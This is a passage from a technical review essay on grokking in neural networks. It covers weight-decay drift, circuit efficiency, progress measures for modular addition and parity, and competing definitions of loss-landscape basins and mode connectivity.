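The efficiency argument says which solution should win in the end, but not how the network gets there. Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, derived the path for training with very small steps and weak weight decay. At first, the network follows almost the same path as it would without weight decay, down to a perfect fit. At times of order 1/γ, it then starts to drift along the zero-loss set. The drift follows

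dθ/dt = −γPθ,

where P keeps only the part of θ that points along flat directions of the set. This is the general form of the slow movement along the valley ab = 1 toward (1, 1).

In one experiment, a model had to fill in a 20 × 20 table of numbers from half its entries. The table had rank 3, so it was a sum of three simple patterns, but the model could represent up to ten. With γ = 0.001, the model fitted the known entries by about t = 1 using more than three patterns. From about t = 100, all but three of the patterns faded, and by t = 10,000 the model had recovered the original table.

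The theorem covers only the parameter norm, not test performance. It also excludes classification tasks that the network can fit perfectly, because without weight decay the scores would grow forever and training would never reach zero loss with finite weights. So it doesn't strictly cover modular addition with the usual loss. It doesn't strictly cover the AdamW optimiser either. Boursier and colleagues show only that the drift approaches points where the norm can't fall further at first order, so the norm could be lower elsewhere on the zero-loss set.

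Whether the right rule has the smallest norm depends on the task. In *Mapping the Solution-Set Structure of Grokking on Latin Squares*, Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied the smallest-norm networks that score the right answer at least 1 higher than any other answer on every training pair. For modular addition and similar operations, they proved that even the worst of these networks gets almost all unseen pairs right as the number of symbols grows, with the training fraction held fixed. No method can do this for typical random tables in which every symbol appears once per row and column. In their experiments with 97 symbols, all 30 runs on a relabelled addition table memorised and then generalised, while 24 runs on random tables ended below 0.14% test accuracy. The proof doesn't establish that ordinary training reaches a smallest-norm network.

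### The table and the two-part rule with weight decay

The model with n table entries m and a rule g = uv satisfies the conditions of Boursier and colleagues. Without weight decay, it stopped at whatever mixture first fitted the data. With weight decay and u = v, the rates of change become

dm/dt = r − γm,  dg/dt = 2g(nr − γ),

where r = 1 − m − g is the error. During the drift, m + g stays close to 1, so the changes in m and g must cancel. This requires a small remaining error of r = γ(1 + g)/(1 + 2ng), and substituting it gives

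dg/dt = 2γg(n − 1 − ng)/(1 + 2ng).

While g is small, it grows exponentially at a rate of about 2γ(n − 1). It stops growing at g = 1 − 1/n, which gives the perfect fit with the smallest norm. Each table entry is then 1/n.

With three examples and an initial g of 0.0001, the training error falls below 1% at about t = 4, when the rule supplies only 0.03 of the answer. With γ = 0.001, the rule's share doesn't reach ½ until about t = 2,350, and it ends at 0.67. Predictions on unseen examples therefore improve long after the network has fitted the training data. With γ = 0.01, the delay is about ten times shorter and the endpoint is nearly the same.

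The rule's initial strength affects the delay but no longer the endpoint. If g starts at 0.000001 instead, it reaches ½ at about t = 3,500. But if it starts at exactly zero, it stays there, because weight decay can only enlarge a rule that already exists.

Neither curvature nor the LLC can explain this drift. The LLC stays constant, and weight decay moves the network into a sharper region, raising the trace of the Hessian from about 3.2 to 7. The sharpening is consistent with the shrinking basin that Fan and colleagues measured during grokking.

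The model also has a version of ungrokking. If a network with g = 0.9 continues training on two examples, g falls to 0.5, and with one example it falls toward zero. The effect changes gradually with dataset size, whereas the networks of Varma and colleagues lost their test accuracy over a narrow range of sizes.

### Rising norms and numerical limits

Networks can grok without weight decay while their norm rises, which shouldn't happen if a falling norm causes grokking. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, trained networks on 40% of the pairs in addition modulo 113. With the usual loss and no weight decay, the networks only memorised. The researchers traced this to rounding errors. The loss depends on a sum of exponentials of the scores, and in 32-bit arithmetic, adding anything smaller than 2⁻²³ to 1 leaves 1 unchanged. So once the right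 score exceeds the others by about 16, the computer records a loss of exactly zero, and the gradient that would strengthen the right answer vanishes.

They replaced the exponential with a function that grows more slowly. The networks then grokked without weight decay, although their norm increased substantially. They also found that, after memorisation, most of the gradient goes into scaling up the existing scores, which lowers the loss without changing any answer. Networks trained with an optimiser that removes this part of the gradient generalised with hardly any delay. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) likewise reports grokking on modular arithmetic with rising norms and no weight decay, and concludes that grokking doesn't require the norm to fall.

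These results refute the claim that the norm has to fall, but they don't settle whether efficiency matters, because efficiency is output per unit of norm and can rise while the norm grows. In a two-layer ReLU network without biases, halving every parameter divides the scores by four. Suppose one network has norm 10 and a gap of 4 between the right score and the next best, and another has norm 20 and a gap of 32. Scaled down to norm 10, the second network would have a gap of 8, so it is more efficient despite its larger norm. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their theory is incomplete for networks trained without weight decay, but suggest that gradient descent itself may favour efficient circuits. To check this, we would need to measure score gaps at equal norm in the networks that grok while their norm grows.

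L2 norm may also be only one of several quantities that can play this role. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) produced grokking with a penalty that favours sparse solutions, in which most parameters are zero. Deeper networks grokked without even that penalty.

Another proposed cause of grokking is "slingshots", bursts of instability in adaptive optimisers such as Adam. According to *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025), Thilak and colleagues (2022) observed that these bursts and rapid increases in norm accompany the change in test performance. Slingshots might help explain grokking without weight decay, but they can't be necessary, since Varma and colleagues saw none in most of their experiments.

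### From fixed features to learned features

*Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) attributes the delay to a late shift from lazy to rich training. In lazy training, the parameters move so little that the network behaves like a linear model. Its features, the quantities its inner layers compute from the input, stay roughly as they were at initialisation, and training only recombines them. In rich training, the features themselves change. On this account, a network groks if its initial features suit the task badly but can still fit the training data, and better features develop only later. It also needs enough data to generalise eventually, but not so much that test loss falls together with training loss.

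Large initial weights make training lazier, so the experiments in Omnigrok fit this account too. But other changes, such as scaling down the network's output, can alter laziness without changing the initial norm. *Position* (2025), a paper on simplified linear networks, reports that Kumar and colleagues removed the delay with such methods. That is good evidence that norm alone doesn't set the delay, but weaker evidence about which algorithm the network learns, because a network that learns features early may still end up with the more efficient circuit.

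The sources disagree about whether grokking requires weight decay in regression, where the network predicts numbers and the loss is squared error. Boursier and colleagues know of no case without it, whereas Prieto and colleagues cite Kumar and others for such a case. *Omnigrok* also reports delayed generalisation on a molecule task with zero weight decay. The disagreement may be partly about when a network counts as having fitted its data. Training stops at an exact fit because the gradient is zero, but a small remaining error can still drive slow changes in the features.

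### Holding the norm in place

Most experiments on weight decay change the norm and the speed of training together. Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, tried to separate them. They recorded the norm at which freely trained networks generalised on modular addition, then trained new copies with the norm fixed at values from 0.85 to 1.15 times that. The copies all generalised, so they didn't have to pass through a critical norm. The delay before they generalised grew exponentially with the norm, and by the fitted formula, a norm 10% higher roughly doubled it. Rescaling the network once and then letting its norm change freely had little effect.

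This counts against the idea that a network generalises only once its norm falls into the right range. It is easier to reconcile with circuit efficiency, because at a fixed total norm, moving some of that norm from an inefficient table to an efficient rule still increases the scores and lowers the loss. The experiment shows that norm controls when these networks generalise, but every copy reached the same kind of solution, so it doesn't show that norm controls which solution they reach.

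*Deep Grokking* (2024) compared networks trained on different amounts of data and found that their norms followed nearly the same curve even though the networks generalised differently. Total norm alone is therefore a poor progress measure. Efficiency could still matter, because networks with the same total norm can divide it differently between a memorised table and a general rule.

In *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025) found general solutions with WanD, an optimiser they built from a method physicists use to explore rarely visited states. On modular addition, networks trained with WanD took about as long to generalise as those trained with AdamW, but did so almost immediately after memorising the training data. They often ended at a high norm, with no constraint on the weights. The researchers present this as a counterexample to the theory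 that networks grok only because their norm falls into a favourable band.

High-norm general solutions must exist, because rescaling the layers of a ReLU network can raise its norm without changing its outputs. An optimiser can also reach them directly, which is the more important finding. So a network doesn't need low norm to compute the rule, and any prediction based on norm has to specify the optimiser. Norm may still decide the outcome under AdamW with weight decay.

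### Norm as a form of volume

The norm account does not require measuring basin width, but it overlaps with the volume hypothesis because a Gaussian prior gives low-norm regions more volume. A Gaussian prior with standard deviation σ adds |θ|²/(2σ²) to the negative log posterior. Weight decay in plain gradient descent corresponds to adding γ|θ|²/2 to the loss, which is the same term if γ = 1/σ². Zhang and colleagues similarly argue that flatness and norm are informative together because their combination reflects volume.

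The two accounts can still predict different solutions, because sampling by volume also favors wide solutions, while gradient descent with weight decay favors only low norm. Distinguishing them would require a task with a narrow, low-norm solution and a wide, higher-norm solution that has more volume under the prior.

The starting point, rather than the norm, may also determine which general circuit a network learns. Varma and colleagues speculate that the sets of circles a network can use for modular addition differ in efficiency, and that the random initialisation determines which set gradient descent finds. If the drift toward lower norm stops at the nearest local minimum of the norm, a network could keep a less efficient version of the rule indefinitely.

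## Does the general algorithm appear suddenly or grow gradually?

In the random-walk account, nothing inside a network should move steadily closer to the rule before test accuracy suddenly rises. If partly built circuits steer training instead, the rule should already be present and growing while test accuracy is still low. To tell which account is right, we need to measure how much of the rule a partly trained network contains. Nanda and colleagues could do this because they had already worked out how their finished network adds.

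### Addition on a circle

The method is easier to follow with a smaller modulus. For addition modulo 7, place the numbers 0 to 6 evenly around a circle, about 51.4° apart. To add 5 and 4:

1. Turn the numbers into angles, 257.1° for 5 and 205.7° for 4.
2. Add the angles. The sum is 462.9°, which points in the same direction as 102.9° because a full turn changes nothing.
3. Give each candidate answer a score equal to the cosine of the difference between its own angle and 102.9°.

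The number 2 lies at 102.9°, so it gets the highest possible score, 1. Its neighbours 1 and 3 get 0.62, and the other numbers get negative scores.

The network represents each angle by its sine and cosine. Its first layer looks these up for each input, and the attention heads and hidden neurons combine them using the identities

cos(u + v) = cos u cos v − sin u sin v,
sin(u + v) = sin u cos v + cos u sin v.

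The last layer compares the result with each candidate answer.

On this circle, the right answer scores only 0.38 more than its neighbours. A second circle, with consecutive numbers twice as far apart, gives those neighbours a score of −0.22. If we add the scores from both circles, the right answer gets 2 and no other answer gets more than 0.40. A circle's frequency is the number of times we go around it while counting from 0 back to 0, so these two circles have frequencies 1 and 2.

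With modulus 113 there are 56 distinct frequencies, and the finished network relies on five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. One frequency alone would barely separate the correct answer from some wrong ones. At frequency 14, eight steps make almost exactly one full turn, so an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998. At frequency 35, the same answer scores −0.990. Both frequencies give high scores to an answer that is wrong by 16, but frequency 52 gives it a negative score.

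Nanda and colleagues checked this description by replacing parts of the network with its formulas. Of the 512 hidden neurons, 433 responded mainly to a single frequency, and replacing their activity with formulas in that frequency raised the loss by only 3%. Replacing the network's scores with a weighted sum of five cosines lowered the test loss from 0.00000024 to 0.00000005, so whatever the network computed outside those five frequencies slightly increased the loss. Four more networks, trained from other random starting points, learned the same method with three or four frequencies each, and the frequencies differed from run to run.

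### Measuring the rule and the table separately

Once the key frequencies are known, researchers can use them to test earlier versions of the network. Nanda and colleagues saved copies of the network during training and split their scores into waves, as one splits a sound into pure tones. From these waves they computed two progress measures, which are quantities that change smoothly inside a network before its behaviour changes abruptly.

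The restricted loss is calculated using only the constant term and the waves that depend on the sum of the inputs at the five key frequencies. If it is low, the rule could do the task without the rest of the network. The excluded loss is measured on the training pairs after removing only the key frequencies. A lookup table should not rely on a few particular frequencies, so removing five should hardly damage it. A low excluded loss therefore means that the network can still answer the training pairs from memory.

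Training ran for 40,000 epochs. An epoch is one pass through the training data, which is a single optimiser step in full-batch training. The changes fell into three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | flat | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

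During the middle phase, training and test loss hardly moved for 8,000 epochs, but the excluded loss rose. This means the network was relying more and more on the rule for training answers it already got right, a change that the training and test curves didn't show. The sum of the squared weights fell over the same period, so Nanda and colleagues infer that weight decay was probably driving this shift.

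The other four networks went through the same phases. All five finished memorising by about epoch 1,400, but they reached the later phases at different times. In a two-layer transformer, the excluded loss also changed fairly smoothly before grokking.

The partial-circuit view predicts this gradual growth, while a random walk doesn't. But gradual growth doesn't favour partial circuits over parameter norm, because weight decay also makes the rule grow steadily in the model with a table and a two-part rule, while the training data stay fitted. The two views differ over what drives the growth.

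### Why accuracy jumps when the circuit does not

A steadily growing rule can produce a sudden change in the answers, because the table interferes with it. The table has no entry for an unseen pair, but it still contributes scores, and these can favour a wrong answer. Suppose the table gives a wrong answer a lead of 8 over the right one, while the rule gives the right answer a lead of 5. The network answers wrongly, and it still does if the rule's lead grows to 7. Once the table's lead drops below 7, the network answers correctly. If many unseen pairs reach this point at about the same time, test accuracy jumps.

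Nanda and colleagues found direct support for this explanation. When they kept only the five key frequencies during training, accuracy was higher than in the intact network, so the network had in effect learned to generalise before the interference was gone. Test accuracy approached 100% only after about 10,000 epochs, during cleanup, as weight decay removed the table.

The rule improved gradually in the sense that it got measurably better for thousands of epochs before the jump, but the rate was not constant. The restricted loss bends where grokking begins, so the rule's rate of improvement changed there, and the weights became concentrated in a few frequencies mostly during cleanup.

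### A path without batch noise

The main experiment had no batch noise, so the training pairs, initial parameters and settings determined the whole path of training, apart from rounding.

Noise from other sources is harder to rule out. The two-layer networks went through slingshots, though many of the one-layer networks grokked without any. Nanda and colleagues replaced weight decay with dropout, which switches off a random set of neurons at each step. They trained three networks with 20% of the neurons off and three with 50% off, and all six grokked. A penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values never produced grokking.

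The dropout result is compatible with noise playing a role, but dropout also penalises any solution that fails when a few neurons are missing, so it favours computation shared by many neurons. Nanda and colleagues speculate that weight decay has a similar effect, and that the general algorithm benefits because it spreads its work over many neurons. Noise can accompany grokking and may help it, but the main experiment shows that grokking doesn't require it.

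### The first 1,400 epochs

The discussion around *Visible loss landscape basins don’t correspond to distinct algorithms* includes a stronger version of this finding, in which the gradient points toward the general algorithm "the entire time". Nanda and colleagues instead report that the network doesn't use the final frequencies during memorisation, and that the restricted loss starts to fall only afterwards. In their experiment, the circuit grows from about epoch 1,400, well before the jump.

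A nearly flat restricted loss early in training doesn't show that the circuit was absent. A network that gives all 113 answers equal probability has a loss of 4.73. If a faint circuit gives the right answer a logit lead of 0.01 over the others, the restricted loss drops to 4.72, a difference too small to notice on a graph. Suppose the lead then grows exponentially from 0.01 to 10. Halfway through that time, it is only about 0.3, and the restricted loss is still 4.4. A circuit that had been growing at a steady percentage rate since the first step would therefore look inactive for a long while.

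Measurements of the weights are more sensitive, but their results differ slightly between runs. Nanda and colleagues tracked how unevenly the weights were spread over the frequencies. In the main run, this unevenness stayed fairly flat during memorisation. In the four other runs, it rose slowly during memorisation and circuit formation, then quickly during cleanup. This suggests that the general algorithm may begin to form during memorisation in some networks.

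*Survival of the Fittest Representation* (2024) measured how strong each frequency was in the random initial embedding, the part of the network that represents the input numbers. Across 50 trials from each of ten such embeddings, frequencies that started stronger were more likely to be in the finished network, with a correlation of 0.85 between initial strength and survival. In an experiment that set one frequency strong, a second weaker, and all the others to nearly zero, the strongest always survived. The second survived more often the stronger it started, but sometimes a frequency that started near zero survived instead.

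Theory also supports an early start, at least in idealised networks. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) derives the leading terms of the gradient for two-layer networks that learn modular addition. Each frequency evolves almost independently of the others because the addition table is symmetric, which explains the few strong frequencies in trained networks. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) analyses neurons that start with a small random signal at a single frequency. It proves that other frequencies remain negligible early in training, while the gradient aligns the timing of the neuron's input and output waves.

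These results make it plausible that the gradient amplifies faint versions of the rule from the start. But the second analysis assumes a convenient starting point, and a random 30% of the addition table has only approximately the symmetry of the full table. Neither result includes measurements of the circuit during the first 1,400 epochs of the original experiment, when memorisation dominates the gradient. In *Grokking, memorization, and generalization*, a forum dialogue with Dmitry, Kaarel leaves open whether the circuit grows exponentially throughout training or the network first jumps around at random until it lands on a tiny version of the circuit. Full-batch training makes random jumping unlikely in this experiment, but there could still be a period in which the circuit neither grows nor shrinks.

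### Hidden progress on a task that looks like guesswork

In a parity task, the input is n bits, each +1 or −1, and the answer is the product of k of them. The network has to learn which k. A rule that misses one relevant bit does no better than guessing, so it seems that a network could find the right k bits only by luck.

Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained many kinds of network on such tasks, mostly with new random examples at every step. Nearly all of them showed a long plateau and then a rapid drop in error. Several observations contradicted the idea that the networks were searching blindly during the plateau:

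- Blind search sometimes succeeds early. There are 19,600 ways to choose 3 bits from 50, so a learner that guessed among them would succeed within 1,000 guesses about 5% of the time. In a million training runs, no network succeeded near the start.
- When networks started from the same parameters but saw different random batches, they took similar amounts of time. Most of the variation came from the starting parameters and not from the noise in SGD.
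- A wider network should speed up a blind search, because it can try more possibilities at once. Beyond a certain width, extra neurons brought no further gain.

The second observation is especially hard to explain as a random walk, because these networks were trained with batch noise, and the noise had little effect on when they succeeded.

Barak and colleagues traced the progress to the gradient. Suppose a single ReLU neuron has five inputs, the right answer is the parity of the first two, and all the weights start at 1. The loss is minus the product of the output and the right answer, so it is lower when they agree. Averaged over all 32 possible inputs, the gradient is −3/16 for each relevant weight and +1/16 for each irrelevant one. The first step of gradient descent therefore raises the two relevant weights and lowers the other three, even though a single ReLU neuron can't compute parity.

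The gradient contains this information because the neuron's on-off switch works like a majority vote over the inputs. The gradient for a relevant weight measures how strongly the vote correlates with a product of k − 1 bits, and for an irrelevant weight, with a product of k + 1 bits. The correlation is stronger with the shorter product. The gap shrinks in proportion to n^(−(k−1)/2) as the string length n grows, so a network trained on small batches needs many steps to average out the noise. Barak and colleagues proved that a two-layer network can learn parity this way, but the proof requires large batches and specially chosen initial weights. They didn't prove the small-batch case, although their networks learned parity with batches as small as one example.

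They also proved that a plateau can occur without noise. Suppose the output is a product of three weighted sums. Each sum covers 10,000 inputs, only one of which is relevant, and every weight starts at 1. Under the average gradient, with very small steps, the irrelevant weights don't move, and each relevant weight w grows at the rate w². So w = 1/(1 − t), which reaches 2 at t = 0.5, 10 at t = 0.9 and 100 at t = 0.99.

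The irrelevant inputs in each sum add up to a random number of typical size 100, which is much larger than a relevant weight of 10. The error therefore stays above 49%, barely better than chance, until about t = 0.97, and then falls to zero before t = 1. This drop is sudden even though the relevant weights grow the whole time and the network crosses no barrier.

Whether the error on the parity task plateaus and then changes abruptly also depends on the architecture. In wide two-layer networks with polynomial neurons, the error fell steadily from the beginning.

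### A few neurons take over

Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, found a change that looks more sudden. They trained networks with 1,000 hidden neurons on a 40-bit parity task in which only 3 bits were relevant. They used a fixed set of 1,000 examples so that the networks could memorise before they generalised. After grokking, 6 neurons reproduced all of the network's predictions in three of five runs, and 8 neurons did so in the other two.

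They then followed those neurons back through training. Until slightly before the jump, the neurons had the same average norm as the others. Their norm then grew rapidly while the rest of the network decayed. At the same time, these few neurons began to account for the network's answers on unseen examples, and the remaining neurons accounted for them less well.

Norm is an imperfect measure of progress because it can barely change while a few weights grow a lot, so the circuit may not have formed shortly before the jump, as the norm suggests. In the example with three sums, a relevant weight can rise from 1 to 10 while the norm of the 10,000 weights in its sum rises only from 100 to 100.5. With 40 inputs, the norm is more sensitive. If all 40 weights start equal and the three relevant ones double, it rises by 11%. The networks could therefore have made some progress early on that the norm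 didn't show, but the relevant weights probably didn't grow much. Merrill and colleagues trained with batches of 32, so noise may also have contributed.

Four hidden neurons are enough for this task, but none of their five runs found a circuit that small.

The earlier, memorising part of a network can also be more than a lookup table. Merrill and colleagues trained a transformer on modular addition and found that, before it grokked, its test accuracy was above chance and matched the share of unseen pairs whose reverse was in the training set. A network that has memorised 12 + 30 can answer 30 + 12 if it has learned that order doesn't matter. This intermediate stage did not appear for division, where order does matter. So part of the general solution can appear in the outputs well before the rest.

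### Progress measured with hindsight

The restricted and excluded losses are limited as predictors because researchers have to know which frequencies the finished network uses before they can look for them in the half-trained one. Nanda and colleagues suggest a partial remedy: computing the excluded loss for each of the 56 frequencies separately and taking the largest. The resulting curves were broadly similar. With this method, researchers don't need to know the particular frequencies, only that the solution will consist of frequencies. The losses also can't be used to predict when the jump will come.

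Other measures require less knowledge of the solution the network learns. Barak and colleagues tracked the largest change in any weight since the start of training. It grew during the plateau and behaved differently when they trained a network on pure noise. In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) simplified a network's parameters as far as they could without changing the loss by more than a set amount, then compressed the result. The compressed size rose while the networks memorised and fell as they generalised. Networks without regularisation (weight decay or another method that favours simplicity) never generalised, and their compressed size stayed high.

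However, file size doesn't show when the rule began to form. It could fall because the table is disappearing as well as because the rule is growing, and during memorisation the table's growth would completely hide a small rule. Measures that use knowledge of the circuit can separate the two, so it is hard to avoid relying on hindsight.

Partial progress also doesn't guarantee that a network will learn the general algorithm. In *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026) trained networks on addition modulo 97, using a train-test split that prevented grokking. Test accuracy stayed low across ten seeds. Some frequencies still became stronger than others in the weights, though far less sharply than in a network that grokked. Tian and colleagues conclude that this signal is a misleading measure of progress, since it can appear as slight progress where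 none follows.

The weakly concentrated frequencies could also be the remains of a rule that stopped growing. In the model with a table and a two-part rule, a rule that starts weak and has few examples to support it grows a little, then stops when the table has removed the error. The frequencies would then be a sign of real progress, and the mistake would be to treat them as a forecast. Computing the excluded loss in these networks would show whether the faint frequencies contribute to the training answers. Either way, a researcher who sees a partial circuit can't yet tell whether it will take over.

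### What a defender of basins can still hold

These experiments count against one account of how a network reaches a large basin, but the volume hypothesis doesn't depend on that account. A network could move steadily toward a large region, with internal progress visible throughout, and still end up there because the region is large. In the same dialogue, Dmitry even calls the parity experiments the strongest evidence that grokking is a competition between a large basin and many small ones. But Dmitry uses "basin" very loosely, almost as a synonym for "circuit", so this interpretation isn't based on any measurement of width or volume.

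A defender of this view would need to explain what moves the network toward the larger region when there is no batch noise. The step size is one candidate, since larger steps took gradient descent to flatter points without any noise in the two-parameter model f(x) = abx. But when Nanda and colleagues removed weight decay and kept the step size, the network didn't grok and its excluded loss didn't rise, so the step size alone was not enough for it to learn the rule in that run. Prieto and colleagues later achieved grokking without weight decay by dealing with rounding errors. Their result suggests that rounding errors may also have affected the earlier run, but it doesn't show that flatness was responsible for grokking.

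Volume could also matter at initialization. If many parameter settings compute a rule, a random network may be more likely to contain a faint version of it, which gradient descent then amplifies. A defender of the volume explanation could then accept the evidence for hidden progress and argue that volume takes effect through partial circuits.

The competition between frequencies shows a limit of that defence. With a prime modulus, multiplying every number by the same nonzero factor turns a correct addition into another correct addition and one frequency into another. The network receives the numbers as arbitrary symbols, so this relabelling does not affect its architecture or random initialisation. Over the full addition table, solutions built on frequency 14 must therefore fill exactly as much volume as solutions built on frequency 35, and a random training set disturbs this equality only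 slightly. Volume is therefore almost no help in predicting which frequency will win, whereas in *Survival of the Fittest Representation* the initial strength of each frequency predicted the winner well. Volume may still explain why networks learn to add on circles, but which circles they use depends on their initial weights.

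## Can one basin hold several algorithms?

Midway through grokking, a network contains both a lookup table and a rule that is still developing. Researchers define "basin" in several ways, and whether the network is then in one basin or has passed through many depends on the definition.

### Four meanings of "basin"

*Visible loss landscape basins don't correspond to distinct algorithms* defines a basin as a region that would be visible in a plot of the loss. Such a basin corresponds to whichever algorithm currently most affects performance. One basin can hold two algorithms because the network can learn another while descending the basin.

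A commenter under the post used a much stricter definition of a basin. Two points are in the same basin only if the network's internal symmetries turn one into the other, so they share intermediate steps as well as answers. Adding or removing any elementary piece of circuitry moves the network to a different basin. The commenter pictured the perfect fits as connected canyons, some broad and some narrow. On this picture, a grokking network passes through dozens of basins or more between the time its training loss flattens and the time it generalises. It enters the general algorithm's basin only at the end and stays there because no other basin is as large or has as many dimensions.

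Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, define a basin by averaging networks. For any networks w₁ to wₖ in the basin, and any positive weights α₁ to αₖ that add up to 1,

L(α₁w₁ + … + αₖwₖ) ≤ ε + α₁L(w₁) + … + αₖL(wₖ).

For two networks, this means that the straight line between them has no loss barrier higher than ε. Tian and colleagues use the loosest definition, the low-loss region, containing every parameter setting whose loss on a dataset is below a chosen threshold.

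In the model with table entries m and a two-part rule g = uv, the perfect fits (m + g = 1) form one smooth surface, so they belong to a single low-loss region. Each value of g gives a different mixture of table and rule. Under the commenter's definition, each mixture is a separate basin, so this one region contains infinitely many basins.

### A definition that cannot fail

The commenter's definition makes "one basin, one algorithm" true whatever happens in training, because any change of algorithm counts as a new basin. Another reader asked whether a training graph from Nanda and colleagues contradicted the idea of dozens of basins. The commenter said no, because the network adds or removes circuitry throughout all the phases, but it is hard to see what graph could have led to a different answer.

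The additional claim that training ends in the basin with the most dimensions could be wrong. To test it, we would have to count the free dimensions of each candidate algorithm separately and check whether the count predicts the outcome. The LLC, which the commenter calls the real log canonical threshold, is a natural measure for this.

In the model with a table and a rule, the count doesn't predict which algorithm the network learns. The only symmetry multiplies u by some number and divides v by it, so every basin is one-dimensional, yet weight decay moves the network from small g to large g. These basins also have no volume, because any change in g leads out of them. To compare the volumes of "the table" and "the rule", we would first have to group the mixtures, for example by counting everything with g above ½ as the rule, but the strict definition gives no reason to choose that cutoff.

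### Straight and curved paths

Studies of mode connectivity replace these verbal distinctions with measurements along paths. A straight path between networks θ₁ and θ₂ consists of the points

(1 − t)θ₁ + tθ₂,

with t running from 0 to 1. A quadratic path bends toward a third point θ₁₂:

(1 − t)²θ₁ + 2t(1 − t)θ₁₂ + t²θ₂.

Researchers find θ₁₂ by training it to keep the loss low along the whole curve.

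Suppose θ₁ is the pure table, with m = 1 and u = v = 0, and θ₂ is the pure rule, with m = 0 and u = v = 1. On the straight path between them, m = 1 − t and g = t², which leaves an error of t − t². Halfway along, the error is ¼ and the loss on each example is 1/32. If the path instead bends toward m = 1, u = v = ½, then m = 1 − t² and g = t². These add up to 1, so the loss is zero along the whole path.

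Whether the straight path has a barrier depends on which parameter setting we use for the table. Setting u = 0 and v = 1 also gives a pure table, since uv is still zero. The straight path from there has m = 1 − t and g = t, with no barrier. The two tables give the same answers on every input, but in the second, v already has the value the rule needs. So the same two algorithms can have a straight-line barrier between them or not, depending on the parameter settings that implement them.

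A barrier can even separate two copies of the same function. In the model f(x) = abx, the points (4, ¼) and (¼, 4) are both perfect fits, but halfway between them the loss is about 6.2. Researchers therefore often reorder one network's neurons to match another's as closely as possible before comparing the two. *Git Re-Basin* argues that loss landscapes often contain nearly a single basin after allowing for such reorderings.

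### Language models that fall into two clusters

Juneja and colleagues found a case where training leads to more than one straight-line basin. They analysed 100 copies of BERT, a pretrained language model, each fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the random seed, which set the order of the training data and the initial weights of the last layer.

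A network can do fairly well on this task by answering yes whenever the two sentences share the same words. The researchers tested for this shortcut with a diagnostic set of sentence pairs on which it gives the wrong answer. For example, "The dog scared the cat" doesn't imply that the cat scared the dog.

They measured the convexity gap between each pair of networks, which is the largest barrier on any part of the straight line between them. If the loss at five evenly spaced points is 1, 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 and 1, it never exceeds its value at the ends, but the convexity gap is 0.4 because the loss rises from 0.2 to 0.6 in the middle section.

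The networks formed two clusters, with small gaps inside each and larger gaps between them. On ordinary test pairs, average accuracy was 84.4% in the larger cluster and 83.9% in the smaller one, which had 12 members. On the diagnostic pairs, the averages were 30.1% and 9.6%, respectively. Cluster membership predicted a network's diagnostic score much better than the network's sharpness did.

This is good evidence that straight-line barriers can separate networks with different behaviour. But even the networks in the larger cluster got most of the diagnostic pairs wrong, so neither cluster had learned the right algorithm. Juneja and colleagues suggest that networks in the larger cluster use sentence structure to some extent, while those in the smaller one treat a sentence as an unordered set of words.

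Behaviour also varied within a cluster. Networks on the straight line between two that did badly on the diagnostic pairs had clearly lower loss on those pairs than either endpoint, although their accuracy wasn't always better. So the same basin contained networks that handled the diagnostic pairs differently from the trained ones.

The researchers easily found curved paths between the clusters that avoided the barrier, with nearly constant loss on ordinary data. Many networks along these paths did poorly on the diagnostic pairs, so the connected region contains many networks that use shortcuts, even though gradient descent found networks that did better on those pairs.

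Barriers may still influence training when there is a way around them. In a second task, which involved recognising duplicate questions, networks near the centre of either cluster moved closer to that centre as fine-tuning continued. Some networks near the edge of the worse cluster drifted toward the better one. Juneja and colleagues conclude that the basins can trap training. If so, basins could help predict a network's algorithm once training is under way, but not before it starts, because runs that differed only in random seed ended up in different clusters.

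The pattern isn't universal. RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but longer pretraining, showed no clear clusters, though its barriers were of similar size. On a grammar task, one of 48 networks accounted for all the substantial barriers. The distance between networks also predicted their behaviour well, so it is unclear how much the barriers add to the prediction.

### Image classifiers with a planted shortcut

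In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) created networks with known differences. They took small photographs from ten categories and added a box of 3 × 3 pixels whose position revealed the category. Networks trained on these images relied on the box, while networks trained on the plain photographs relied on the picture. Moving the box to a random position substantially lowered the accuracy of the first group but did not affect the second.

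Both kinds of network do well on images with a correctly placed box. The researchers found quadratic paths between them along which performance stayed high, but the straight paths had barriers, even after they reordered the neurons. A curved path that kept the loss low on one kind of image didn't keep it low when they randomised the box or the picture. The networks along the path therefore relied on different features, although their performance on the data used to find it didn't show this.

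Lubana and colleagues conjecture that two trained networks use different mechanisms if no straight low-loss path joins them, even after allowing for symmetries. A straight low-loss path can also join networks with different mechanisms, as in dsj's example with shared and private weights, so they don't claim the reverse in general.

They also used barriers to change what a network relies on. In one experiment, they trained networks on data in which 70% of the images had a box, then fine-tuned them on 2,500 images without one. They tested the networks on images whose box indicated one category while the picture came from a random one. After ordinary fine-tuning with a small learning rate, the networks still followed the box 91.1% of the time. When the researchers added a term to the loss that favours a barrier on the straight line back to the original network, this fell to 8.3%, about as often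 as by guessing.

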